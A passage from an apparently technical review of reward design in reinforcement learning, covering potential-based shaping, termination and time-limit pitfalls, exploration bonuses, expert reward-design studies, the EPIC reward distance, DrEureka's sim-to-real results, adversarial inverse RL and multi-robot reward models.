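| 2 to 3 | 0.9 × 3 − 2 = 0.7 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.567 |
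| 3 to 4 | 0.9 × 0 − 3 = −3 | 1 | 0.729 | −1.458 |

The contributions add up to 0.729, the same return as without shaping. Pacing between cells 0 and 1 no longer adds to the return, because the move right gives a reward of 0.9 and the move back gives −1, or −0.9 after discounting.

### Why the exact form matters

Ibrahim and colleagues define the shaping reward in this way, with γ multiplying only the next state's potential. Writing γ(Φ(s′) − Φ(s)) instead changes the best policy. In the corridor, the shaping reward is then 0.9 for each move right except the last, −0.9 for each move left, and −2.7 for the last move, before the task reward is added. Walking to cell 3 and then moving back and forth between cells 2 and 3 forever gives a discounted return of about 2.09, compared with about 1.20 for finishing.

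The correct formula imposes a small extra penalty of (1 − γ)Φ for each step the agent spends in a state with potential Φ. If the agent stays there forever, the discounted penalties add up to Φ. The altered formula omits this penalty, so the agent can climb to cell 3 and keep most of the reward it gained on the way.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy look best unless the designer knows more about the environment. For example, suppose an agent can go from A straight to the exit or pass through B first, and the task reward is 0.25 higher for going straight. If a bonus adds 0.5 for moving from A to B and nothing for moving from either place to the exit, the detour looks better by 0.25 even though the direct route is better. A potential-based reward adds the same total to both routes, so it cannot change which one looks better.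 Multiplying the whole reward by a positive number is also safe.

Rewards written by language models usually have no such protection. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that its generated rewards don't follow the potential-based form and that even a one-time milestone bonus can change which run is best. In the corridor, a single reward of 0.5 for touching something two moves out of the way would make the detour worthwhile, because the delay would lose the agent only about 0.14. A bonus may still be harmless in a particular environment, as a reward of 0.2 per move right is there.

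### How episodes end

The proof requires terminal states to have a potential of 0. If cell 4 had a potential of −2, this would subtract 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 from the task reward of 1 for entering it, so the best policy would be never to enter it. Grześ drew attention to this condition in 2017. The condition is easy to break when a neural network learns the potential, because nothing in training makes the network output 0 at the end of an episode.

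Time limits cause a similar problem. Suppose every episode in the corridor stops after nine moves. If a pacing agent is in cell 3 at the cutoff, that cell's potential is never subtracted from its return, which is 0.9⁹ × 3 = 1.16, more than the 0.729 for finishing. The designer can set the potential to 0 at the last step, or use a learner that treats the cutoff as an interruption and estimates the rewards that would have followed. The error is small when episodes are long. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, calculate that with γ = 0.99 and a limit of 324 steps, the potential left in the return is at most about 4% of the largest potential.

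### Potentials that change during training

A designer may want to improve the potential as the agent learns. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the guarantee survives if each move uses the old potential for the state the agent leaves and the new one for the state it enters:

F = γΦ_new(s′) − Φ_old(s).

The terms then cancel as before, because the agent enters and leaves each state under the same version of the potential. Suppose instead that an agent receives 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 for entering cell 2, and the cell's potential drops to 1 before the agent leaves. Leaving then subtracts only 0.9 after discounting, so the agent keeps 0.9 for having been in cell 2 when the potential changed.

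*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* points out that fading out the shaping reward by multiplying the whole term F by a shrinking weight breaks the guarantee. The designer has to multiply each potential by the weight at its own time step instead.

Many learners also store past moves and reuse them, so the stored shaping rewards may come from an outdated potential. Updating only the potential of the state entered stops the potentials from cancelling. Updating the potentials of both the state left and the state entered makes each stored reward valid for the latest version, but gives the learner a new shaped problem after every update. Keeping the original rewards preserves the record of what happened, but mixes rewards from many versions of the potential in each training batch. The survey found no controlled study of which choice works best.

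Mistakes about whether a designed reward preserves the best policy can last for years. In 2015 Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to convert any advice reward into a changing potential, and claimed that this preserved the best policy. Behboudian and colleagues later showed that the method can change the best policy, and that correcting it removed much of its benefit. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes Behboudian and colleagues' replacement, PIES, which reduces the added reward during training so that it has no influence by the end.

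### What the guarantee leaves open

The theorem compares finished policies and puts no limit on how long an agent takes to learn one. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) showed that a learner with shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose action values start at Φ. In the corridor, a shaped Q-learner that starts with all values at 0 updates toward 0.7 after its first move from cell 2 to cell 3. An unshaped learner that starts with values of 2 in cell 2 and 3 in cell 3 updates toward 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, which is also 0.7 above its starting value. The potential is therefore a first guess at the values of states, and a bad guess can slow learning.

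The best guess for each state's potential is its true value under the best policy. In the corridor these values are 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1. Using them as potentials gives every move to the right a total reward of 0 and a move to the left from cell 3 a total reward of −0.19, so the agent can recognise a mistake as soon as it makes one. But the designer would need to have solved the task already to know these values.

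*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that the benefit of shaping depends on the agent's initial action values, and that adding a constant to the potential can increase that benefit. But if we add 10 to the potentials of cells 0 to 3, the first move right gives a reward of 0.9 × 11 − 10 = −0.1. An agent whose action values all start at 0 will then rate this correct move below actions it hasn't tried.

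A limited agent can fail outright even when the reward satisfies every condition of the theorem. Suppose an agent in cell 3 plans two moves ahead, with the cell number as the potential. Finishing gives 1 − 3 = −2, while stepping back and returning gives −1.2 + 0.9 × 0.7 = −0.57, so the agent steps back every time and never reaches the goal. Finishing is sure to look better only at planning depths of 11 moves or more. Dividing the potential by ten solves the problem, and the theorem still holds. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) prevent this failure by keeping the highest potential below the reward for reaching the goal.

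### Safe rewards with very different results

Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured how much the choice of potential matters. Their agent had to cross a nine-by-nine grid divided by a wall or a line of lava with a single gap. It saw only nearby cells and had no memory. One potential used the straight-line distance to the goal, and another used the shortest path through the gap. A third reward gave a bonus for reducing the straight-line distance but no penalty for increasing it, so it was not potential-based. They did ten training runs per condition and chose the main comparisons in advance. The table gives the success rate averaged over all of training.

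| Added reward | Lava, 7×7 view | Lava, 5×5 view | Wall, 7×7 view | Wall, 5×5 view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Straight-line potential | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Shortest-path potential | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Progress bonus without charges | 0.00 | not tested | 0.00 | not tested |

The shortest-path potential helped in the lava task, where the unshaped agent mostly failed because it couldn't find the gap. The straight-line potential pointed towards the lava and didn't clearly help. With the wall and the smaller view, the unshaped agent already did well, and three of the ten runs with the shortest-path potential never learned the task. The researchers suspected that small positive rewards for standing still had trapped those agents. They shifted the potential so that standing still earned a negative reward, but two of ten runs still failed,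 so the cause is unknown.

Shaping also made the agent more likely to fall into lava early in training. The potentials were negative everywhere except at terminal states, so falling into the lava brought an immediate gain. Halfway along the route, with the straight-line potential, stepping into lava gave a reward of about 0.5, compared with about 0.12 for the best step towards the goal. Over a whole episode, the shaping rewards for dying and for succeeding are equal, so dying is never the best policy. But an agent that is still learning responds to the immediate reward. In the first 500,000 steps with the larger view, 53% of episodes with the straight-line potential ended in lava, compared with 23% without shaping.

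Some methods avoid choosing a potential by hand. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) uses the agent's current estimate of each state's value as the potential. Agents trained this way learned faster on Atari games overall, but Khabibullaev and Dandekar note that the method made learning worse in some environments. The method is circular, since the agent learns its estimates partly from rewards that depend on them.

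### Rewards that are sparse and still informative

Potential-based shaping can produce a reward that is hard for a person to read, because almost every move gets its own number, with up to 196 numbers on a seven-by-seven grid with four actions. Devidze developed EXPRD for a teacher who knows the best policy and wants a simpler reward. It searches for a reward that keeps the best behaviour the same, is nonzero in only a few states, and is as informative as possible. In one set of tests, EXPRD measured informativeness over horizons of 1 to 32 moves, so that agents that look only a short way ahead could recognise good actions.

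In the corridor, a teacher could add 0.5 for moving right from cell 2 and −1 for moving left from cell 3, and leave all other rewards unchanged. A loop between those cells then loses 0.4, and walking to the goal is still the best policy. No potential produces these two rewards, but the converse theorem does not rule them out, because the teacher knows the environment and can check directly that the best policy is unchanged.

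The adaptive version, EXPADARD, recalculates the reward from the learner's current policy during training. An agent that already walks from cell 0 to cell 2 gains nothing from rewards in the first two cells, so the teacher can place its few nonzero rewards further along. In Devidze's grid test, three learners with different starting policies received different rewards. EXPADARD keeps the rewards readable by building them from coarse features of the environment, such as whether the agent has picked up a key.

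Both versions suit someone training many learners on a known problem, but not a designer who is using reinforcement learning to find the solution.

### Exploration bonuses that keep the goal

Ordinary novelty bonuses are not potential-based, so they can change which policy is best. Two methods that Forbes and colleagues published in 2024 are designed to prevent this by subtracting every bonus again by the end of the episode, scaled up to offset the discounting. For a bonus of 0.1 on the first move of the corridor, the shaping reward would subtract 0.1 / 0.729 = 0.137 on the fourth, so the bonus's total effect on the discounted return is zero. In small grid worlds with sparse rewards, agents learned worse policies when the bonuses were left uncorrected.

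In Montezuma's Revenge, however, agents with these corrected bonuses did no better than agents with no bonus. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (ADOPS) introduces a less drastic correction, which uses the agent's own estimates of task value. Suppose the current policy is worth 1 on the task and another action is worth 0.8. If we ignore later bonuses, ADOPS limits the bonus for that action to just under 0.2, so its total stays below the policy's value, and leaves smaller bonuses unchanged. ADOPS kept the benefit of exploration in Montezuma's Revenge, but its guarantee assumes that training settles on a stable policy, and in practice it relies on learned value estimates that may be wrong.

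Lidayan and colleagues (2025) took a more general approach. They define the potential over everything the agent has experienced so far, not just its current position. Researchers call the resulting model a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, or BAMDP, because its states include what the agent knows. A shaping reward can then pay for gaining knowledge:

F = γφ(history after the move) − φ(history before the move).

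Suppose φ is the number of corridor cells the agent has ever visited, and all episodes have the same length. The potential can rise to 5 but never fall. While cells remain unvisited, the reward favours finding them. Once the agent has visited all five, shaping adds the same amount to every episode, so it can't favour one policy over another.

Lidayan and colleagues proved that any potential of this kind that has an upper limit and never decreases eventually leaves the agent as close to the best task return as the designer likes, but they did not establish how soon. They also studied meta-learning, where the aim is to find a learning algorithm that does well on average over many possible environments. They proved that a shaping reward preserves the best algorithm in this setting if and only if it is a potential difference over the agent's knowledge.

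### The case for changing the goal

Potential-based additions preserve the best behaviour under the task reward, even if that behaviour is undesirable. For example, if the task reward makes throwing the best way to deliver a parcel, throwing remains best after any such addition. RDA deliberately changed which behaviour was best when it revised its box-pushing reward to require both hands.

Another argument is that some limited agents, such as the worm-hunting agent of Singh and colleagues, need a reward that permanently changes their behaviour. Gupta and colleagues found settings in which potential-based shaping substantially harmed performance. Their method checks a helper's effect on the task return, which the potential-based formula does not do.

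In principle, a method could both adjust an added reward according to measured performance and guarantee that the best policy stays exactly the same, but so far researchers seem to have chosen one or the other. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* classified 21 methods that revise an added reward during training. Six of them use measured performance, and none of those six offers the guarantee. The survey chose its papers by following citations, so this may not hold for the whole field.

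### Direct comparisons

Khabibullaev and Dandekar's progress bonus and straight-line potential use the same distance information, but only the potential penalises moving away from the goal. All 20 runs with the progress bonus failed. An agent could collect about as much reward by moving back and forth between two cells as by walking to the goal. These failures are clear evidence against that bonus, but few advocates of rewards that change which behaviour is best would defend it, and a search that measured success would have discarded it at once.

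Müller and Kudenko ran a fairer test. They had a small vision-language model compare pairs of images from seven robot-arm tasks, and trained a preference model on its choices. They used the preference model either as a potential or as a reward added directly to the sparse task reward, with five runs for each. The two versions did about equally well at opening a window and a microwave. In three other tasks, the direct reward interfered with learning, while the potential improved on the sparse reward. In the last two tasks, where the vision-language model's choices were no better than chance, the potential still did slightly better than the sparse reward, but the direct reward could do worse.

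They also replaced the vision-language model with a program that gave wrong answers at a fixed rate. With 20 runs per setting on the door-opening task, agents still learned when every answer was wrong, though slowly at first. An accuracy of 60% was enough to speed up learning.

These results favour potentials when the source of the reward is unreliable, but they don't show that potentials are always better. A dense reward written by people, which could change the best policy, did much better on the two tasks where the labels were no better than chance. That reward used exact positions, which the vision-language model did not have. The potential version also kept the preference model's output below 0.9, so the size of the added reward may explain part of its advantage over the direct version.

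A search over reward programs could test the question more cleanly. In one group of searches, a language model would write complete rewards, as in Eureka. In the other, the model would write only the potential Φ, and a fixed program would compute γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) and add it to the task reward. With the same model and the same number of training runs in both groups, the difference in task score would show how much guaranteeing that the best behaviour stays the same raises or lowers the score.

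## Does a designed reward still work with another learner or in another environment?

A search for the best reward tests candidates with one learner in one environment. Inference is meant to recover what a person wants, and a reward that describes this should also produce the right behaviour in a different learner or a new robot. In experiments, optimised rewards often fit only one learner, and inferred rewards transfer only under conditions that are easy to miss.

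### Rewards that suit one learner

A reward can compensate for a learner's flaws. Many policy-gradient algorithms omit a discounting term from the exact gradient formula, which biases their updates. Gupta and colleagues prove that a flexible enough reward, tuned together with the discount factor, can make such an algorithm's expected update equal to the unbiased one. The same reward could mislead a learner that has no such bias to correct.

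Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, measured how much the choice of learner matters. They used a version of the hungry and thirsty agent's world with 200-step episodes. The task score is the number of steps without hunger, and a reward again consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. Booth and colleagues trained ten Q-learning agents under each of 5,196 rewards, ranked the rewards by average score, and repeated this with different settings. They also ranked 107 rewards under four algorithms: Q-learning, PPO, A2C and DDQN.

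The table compares the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

| What changed | Rewards ranked | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor, 0.99 or 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor, 0.99 or 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor, 0.8 or 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate, 0.25 or 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| Algorithm, PPO or A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
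| Algorithm, the other five pairs | 107 | −0.08 to 0.13 |

Leaving ties aside, a tau of 0.07 means that the better of two rewards in one setting is also better in the other only about 54% of the time. One reward kept Q-learners free of hunger for about 94,000 of 400,000 steps when γ was 0.8, but for about 13,000 when γ was 0.99.

Part of this effect occurs regardless of how agents learn, because changing γ can change which policy is best, as it does with the corridor's reward per move right. But changing the learning rate can't change the best policy, and the two learning rates still produced nearly unrelated rankings. Noise probably lowers all these figures somewhat, since each score is an average over only ten agents. For PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 rewards was the task score itself.

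### Thirty experts and four numbers

Booth and colleagues then gave the same problem to 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, 17 of them doctoral students. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, with a $10 bonus for the ten best agents. The first 12 worked on a six-by-six grid. Many struggled, so the other 18 got a four-by-four grid.

Sixteen of the 30 participants (53%) submitted a reward that misstated the task. The researchers tested each reward by computing the best policy under it and checking whether that policy did as well on the task as the best policy under the task score. Twenty-five rewards passed when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 passed when the two were as far apart as possible.

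One participant set the reward to 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.5 for being only hungry or only thirsty, and −0.05 for being both. An agent that stays by the water collects about 0.5 per step without eating. Thirst returns with probability 0.1 per step, so an agent that walks three steps to the food arrives without thirst 73% of the time. If the walk takes nine steps, this falls to 39%, and the trip is no longer worthwhile under this reward. The reward was correct only for the easy map, which is the situation that inverse reward design assumes.

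The interviews point to a common cause. Most participants (83%) rated how good each state was and used the ratings as rewards. Only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. Almost all participants (97%) added helper rewards, although every available algorithm could learn from the task score alone.

The study also reports that 68% of experts overfitted their reward to a learning algorithm. That is 15 of the 22 people who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was correct on the easiest maps. The researchers counted a reward as overfitted if one the same person had tried earlier beat it by at least four hunger-free steps per 200-step episode with PPO, A2C or DDQN at standard settings. They did not rerun each participant's own algorithm and settings, so the test shows that people often discarded a reward that would have suited another learner better, but not that the final reward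 was better with their own. Some of the differences were very large. One participant dropped a reward that gave DDQN about 138,000 hunger-free steps in training and submitted one that gave it about 1,000.

These percentages come from one small grid world and an hour's work, so they may not hold for professional projects. But a reward for a real robot has many more than four numbers to set, which leaves more room for mistakes.

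### Measuring the distance between two rewards

If a search gradually discovered what a task requires, its rewards should come to resemble the one that the benchmark's developers wrote. Comparing the numbers directly would be misleading, because shaping and scaling can change every number without changing the best policy. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance called EPIC (equivalent-policy invariant comparison) that ignores such differences. It first converts each reward R to a standard version:

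C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here the agent takes action a in state s and enters state s′, and the capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random. Suppose a shaping term raises the potential of s by 1. R(s, a, s′) then falls by 1, but so does the average of R(s, A, S′), which the formula subtracts, so the two changes cancel. The remaining terms remove the potential of s′ and any constant. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two standard versions over a sample of moves and converts it to a distance:

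distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

Two rewards that differ only by shaping and scale have a distance of 0. The distance is about 0.71 for unrelated rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

Gleave and colleagues proved that a small distance between two rewards limits how much an agent can lose by optimising one instead of the other, even if the environment's transition rule changes. The bound is loose. With γ = 0.99, it multiplies the distance by at least 1,600 times the typical size of the reward. A large distance also does not necessarily mean a large loss.

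*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* used EPIC to compare the best reward from each round of search with the benchmark's own reward. On the Meta-World tasks, rewards from Eureka, RDA and CARD had an EPIC distance of about 0.2 from the benchmark's, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.92. The distance was about 0.3 for rewards from the Gran Turismo method and 0.65 for random rewards. A language model's first attempt is therefore fairly similar to what the developers wrote.

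More rounds did not bring the rewards closer. Across 40 combinations of method and task, the distance fell significantly in one and rose significantly in ten. On four MuJoCo tasks, Eureka's and RDA's rewards also moved further away, and only CARD's moved closer. The rank correlation between distance and score was close to zero (−0.08 on Meta-World and 0.08 on MuJoCo).

The BIRD researchers sampled moves from competent policies, so the distances give little evidence about states that only a failing agent visits. Gleave and colleagues showed this weakness with a reward that matched the true one except near a "mirage", where it was higher than at the real goal. Measured on an expert's moves, its distance from the true reward was almost 0, yet agents trained on it did very badly. The benchmark's reward is also only one team's attempt to describe the task and includes its own helper terms, so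 a reward that differs more from it does not necessarily describe the task less well.

A high score is a reason to use the policy trained during the search, but it is poor evidence that a reward found by search describes the task. Reusing the reward requires separate evidence, such as results from training a second learner with it or testing it in a changed environment.

### From a simulator to a real robot

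A reward found in simulation may depend on physics that differs from the real world's. For example, a simulated robot can score well by straining its motors in ways that a real one cannot. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *DrEureka*, trained a policy for a four-legged robot with a plain Eureka reward, but the real robot did not walk at all when they tested it on a five-metre track.

DrEureka adds three steps to Eureka. First, it prompts the language model for reward terms that encourage safe, smooth motion. It then varies the simulator's physical properties, such as friction, one at a time to find the range over which the first policy still works. Finally, the language model picks ranges within those limits, and the system trains new policies while varying the properties at random within the chosen ranges. This training method, called domain randomisation, prepares a policy for physics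 that nobody has modelled exactly.

| Training setup | Speed on the track (m/s) | Distance covered (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Eureka | 0 | 0 |
| DrEureka's reward without randomisation | 1.21 | 4.17 |
| Human-designed reward and randomisation | 1.32 | 4.17 |
| DrEureka, average of 16 configurations | 1.66 | 4.64 |
| DrEureka, best of 16 configurations | 1.83 | 5.00 |

The first two setups differ only in the reward, so asking for safe motion got the robot to walk instead of standing still. Randomisation accounted for the remaining improvement. The average is a fairer comparison with the human design than the best configuration, because Ma and colleagues identified the best one by testing all 16 on the real robot.

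The choice of configuration mattered more for a robot hand that had 20 seconds to rotate a cube. The best DrEureka policy turned the cube by 9.4 radians, compared with 3.2 for the human design. The average DrEureka policy turned it by 4.7 radians but held it for only 16 seconds. DrEureka also trained the four-legged robot to balance on a yoga ball, a task with no existing reward, and the robot stayed on for an average of 15 seconds in the laboratory.

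All these tests used the reward only in the simulator and then ran the trained policy on the real robot. The results show that a designed reward can train behaviour that still works when the physics changes, if the designer prepares for the change. None of the tests checked whether the reward would still work for further training on the real robot.

### When an inferred reward describes the route

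Many rewards can explain the same demonstrations, and some of them describe the expert's route better than the expert's goal. Suppose an expert in the five-cell corridor always presses a button marked "right", and an algorithm infers a reward for each button in each cell. One reward that fits is the true reward plus shaping, with the true value of each state as its potential:

| | Cell 0 | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 |
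|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press "right" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Press "left" | −0.07 | −0.15 | −0.17 | −0.19 |

Suppose someone wires the motor backwards, so that "right" moves the agent left. With the true reward of 1 for arriving in cell 4, a new agent would learn to press "left" and reach the goal. With the inferred reward, the best policy is to press "right" forever, which keeps the agent in cell 0.

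This is consistent with the shaping theorem, which requires the shaping term to depend on the state the agent enters. The inferred table stores the term by button, and after the rewiring the same button leads to a different state.

### What adversarial inverse reinforcement learning needs

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed a method, AIRL, that tries to separate the goal from the shaping. Like other adversarial methods, AIRL trains a network to tell the expert's moves from the agent's, but it restricts the network to a particular form:

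probability that the expert made the move = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s)), where f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Here π(a|s) is the agent's probability of taking action a in state s. If f could be any function of state and action, it would end up measuring how much better each action is than the expert's usual behaviour, much like the table of buttons. Splitting f into g and h allows h to absorb the shaping. The designer then discards h and keeps g as the reward.

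Fu and colleagues proved that g equals the true reward, up to an added constant, if training succeeds fully and four conditions hold:

- The true reward depends only on the state.
- The learned reward g also depends only on the state.
- Actions have deterministic outcomes.
- The environment links all its states. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one move, or if a chain of such links connects them.

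The corridor meets the last condition only because moving left in cell 0 leaves the agent there. Cell 1 leads to cells 0 and 2, cell 2 to cells 1 and 3, and cell 3 to cells 2 and 4, so these moves link even cells with even cells and odd with odd. Cell 0 links the two groups because it leads to both itself and cell 1. Without that link, no amount of data could rule out a reward that adds one amount in even cells and another in odd cells. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that linking the states is not always enough, and proposes a stricter condition on the matrix of transition probabilities.

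In one test, Fu and colleagues moved the gap in a maze's wall to the other side, and only AIRL with a state-only reward consistently got the agent to the goal. In another, they disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot. A new policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward learned to crawl and scored 130, compared with 316 for a policy trained on the true reward and −59 for one copied from the expert without inferring a reward. Restricting the reward to states can lower performance when the robot and environment stay the same. On a simulated running robot, the state-only version scored 892 and the unrestricted version 1,839, probably because the true reward there includes a penalty for effort, which depends on the action.

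Gleave and colleagues got much worse results on the same kind of maze. The agent trained alongside AIRL's state-only reward scored −5.4, close to the −5.2 of agents trained on the true reward. But new agents trained from scratch on the finished reward scored −27.3, even with the wall in its original place. An inferred reward can therefore also be fitted to one learner. Fu and colleagues had warned that as the agent improves, the reward can stop giving useful guidance to less skilled agents, and they tried to limit this by keeping moves from the previous 20 rounds of training.

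A reward model trained on comparisons did far better in the study by Gleave and colleagues. New agents trained on it scored −5.6 in the original maze and −5.0 in the changed one, where agents trained on the true reward scored −6.6. A program that knew the true reward made the comparisons, so human judgments would probably give a less accurate model.

### Reward models for many robots

Several groups now train one reward model for many tasks and robots, which would save designers from inferring a new reward each time. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned vision-language models to rate a robot's progress from 1 to 5 based on a video of its attempt. Most robot datasets contain only successes, so the team created failures by cutting some videos short and pairing others with a different instruction. For example, they relabelled a video of a robot putting a pepper in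 a pot as a partial failure at putting the pepper on a shelf.

The evaluation covered 22 models and 2,831 attempts by 14 types of robot. The larger RoboReward model, with eight billion parameters, had the lowest average error, 0.67 points. The error was 0.81 for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 0.91 for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model trained for robotics. Both of these models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

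The models' errors varied widely between robots and scenes, which the averages don't show. GPT-5's error was 0.28 on one dataset and 1.37 on another. RoboReward's was 1.39 on a dataset of two-armed robots, more than twice its average. A test on familiar robots can miss such weaknesses. When the researchers left the artificial failures out of their smaller model's training data, its error stayed at about 0.8 on the robot platform that supplied the real failures but rose from 0.85 to 1.45 on the whole benchmark.

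Lee and colleagues also used the models' ratings as rewards for a real robot arm on two tasks not in RoboReward's training data. The table shows success rates over 20 trials.

| Source of the reward | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (the policy before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

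With so few trials, chance could explain the gaps between RoboReward and the person, but probably not its lead over Gemini on the first task. RoboReward therefore transferred well enough to be useful on both new tasks, but these were short, and Lee and colleagues leave longer tasks with several stages to future work.

*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on more than a million recorded attempts, covering 21 types of robot and including many real failures. For successful attempts, the model learns to predict progress that rises steadily from 0 to 1 over the video. This label is crude, because it keeps rising even when the robot pauses. Failed attempts have no such label, so the model learns from them by predicting which of two videos better follows the instruction. In six new scenes at three institutions, it ranked attempts more accurately than earlier models,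 with a rank correlation 14% higher on average. Policies trained with it succeeded 2.4 to 4.5 times as often as those trained with the best alternative.

These results favour training reward models on varied failures, because a learning agent fails in ways that never appear in expert demonstrations. A designer can't predict from them how accurate a model will be on a particular new robot, because the errors in RoboReward's benchmark varied so much. Before using a model to train the robot, a designer can have people rate a few dozen of the robot's attempts, including failures, and compare their ratings with the model's.
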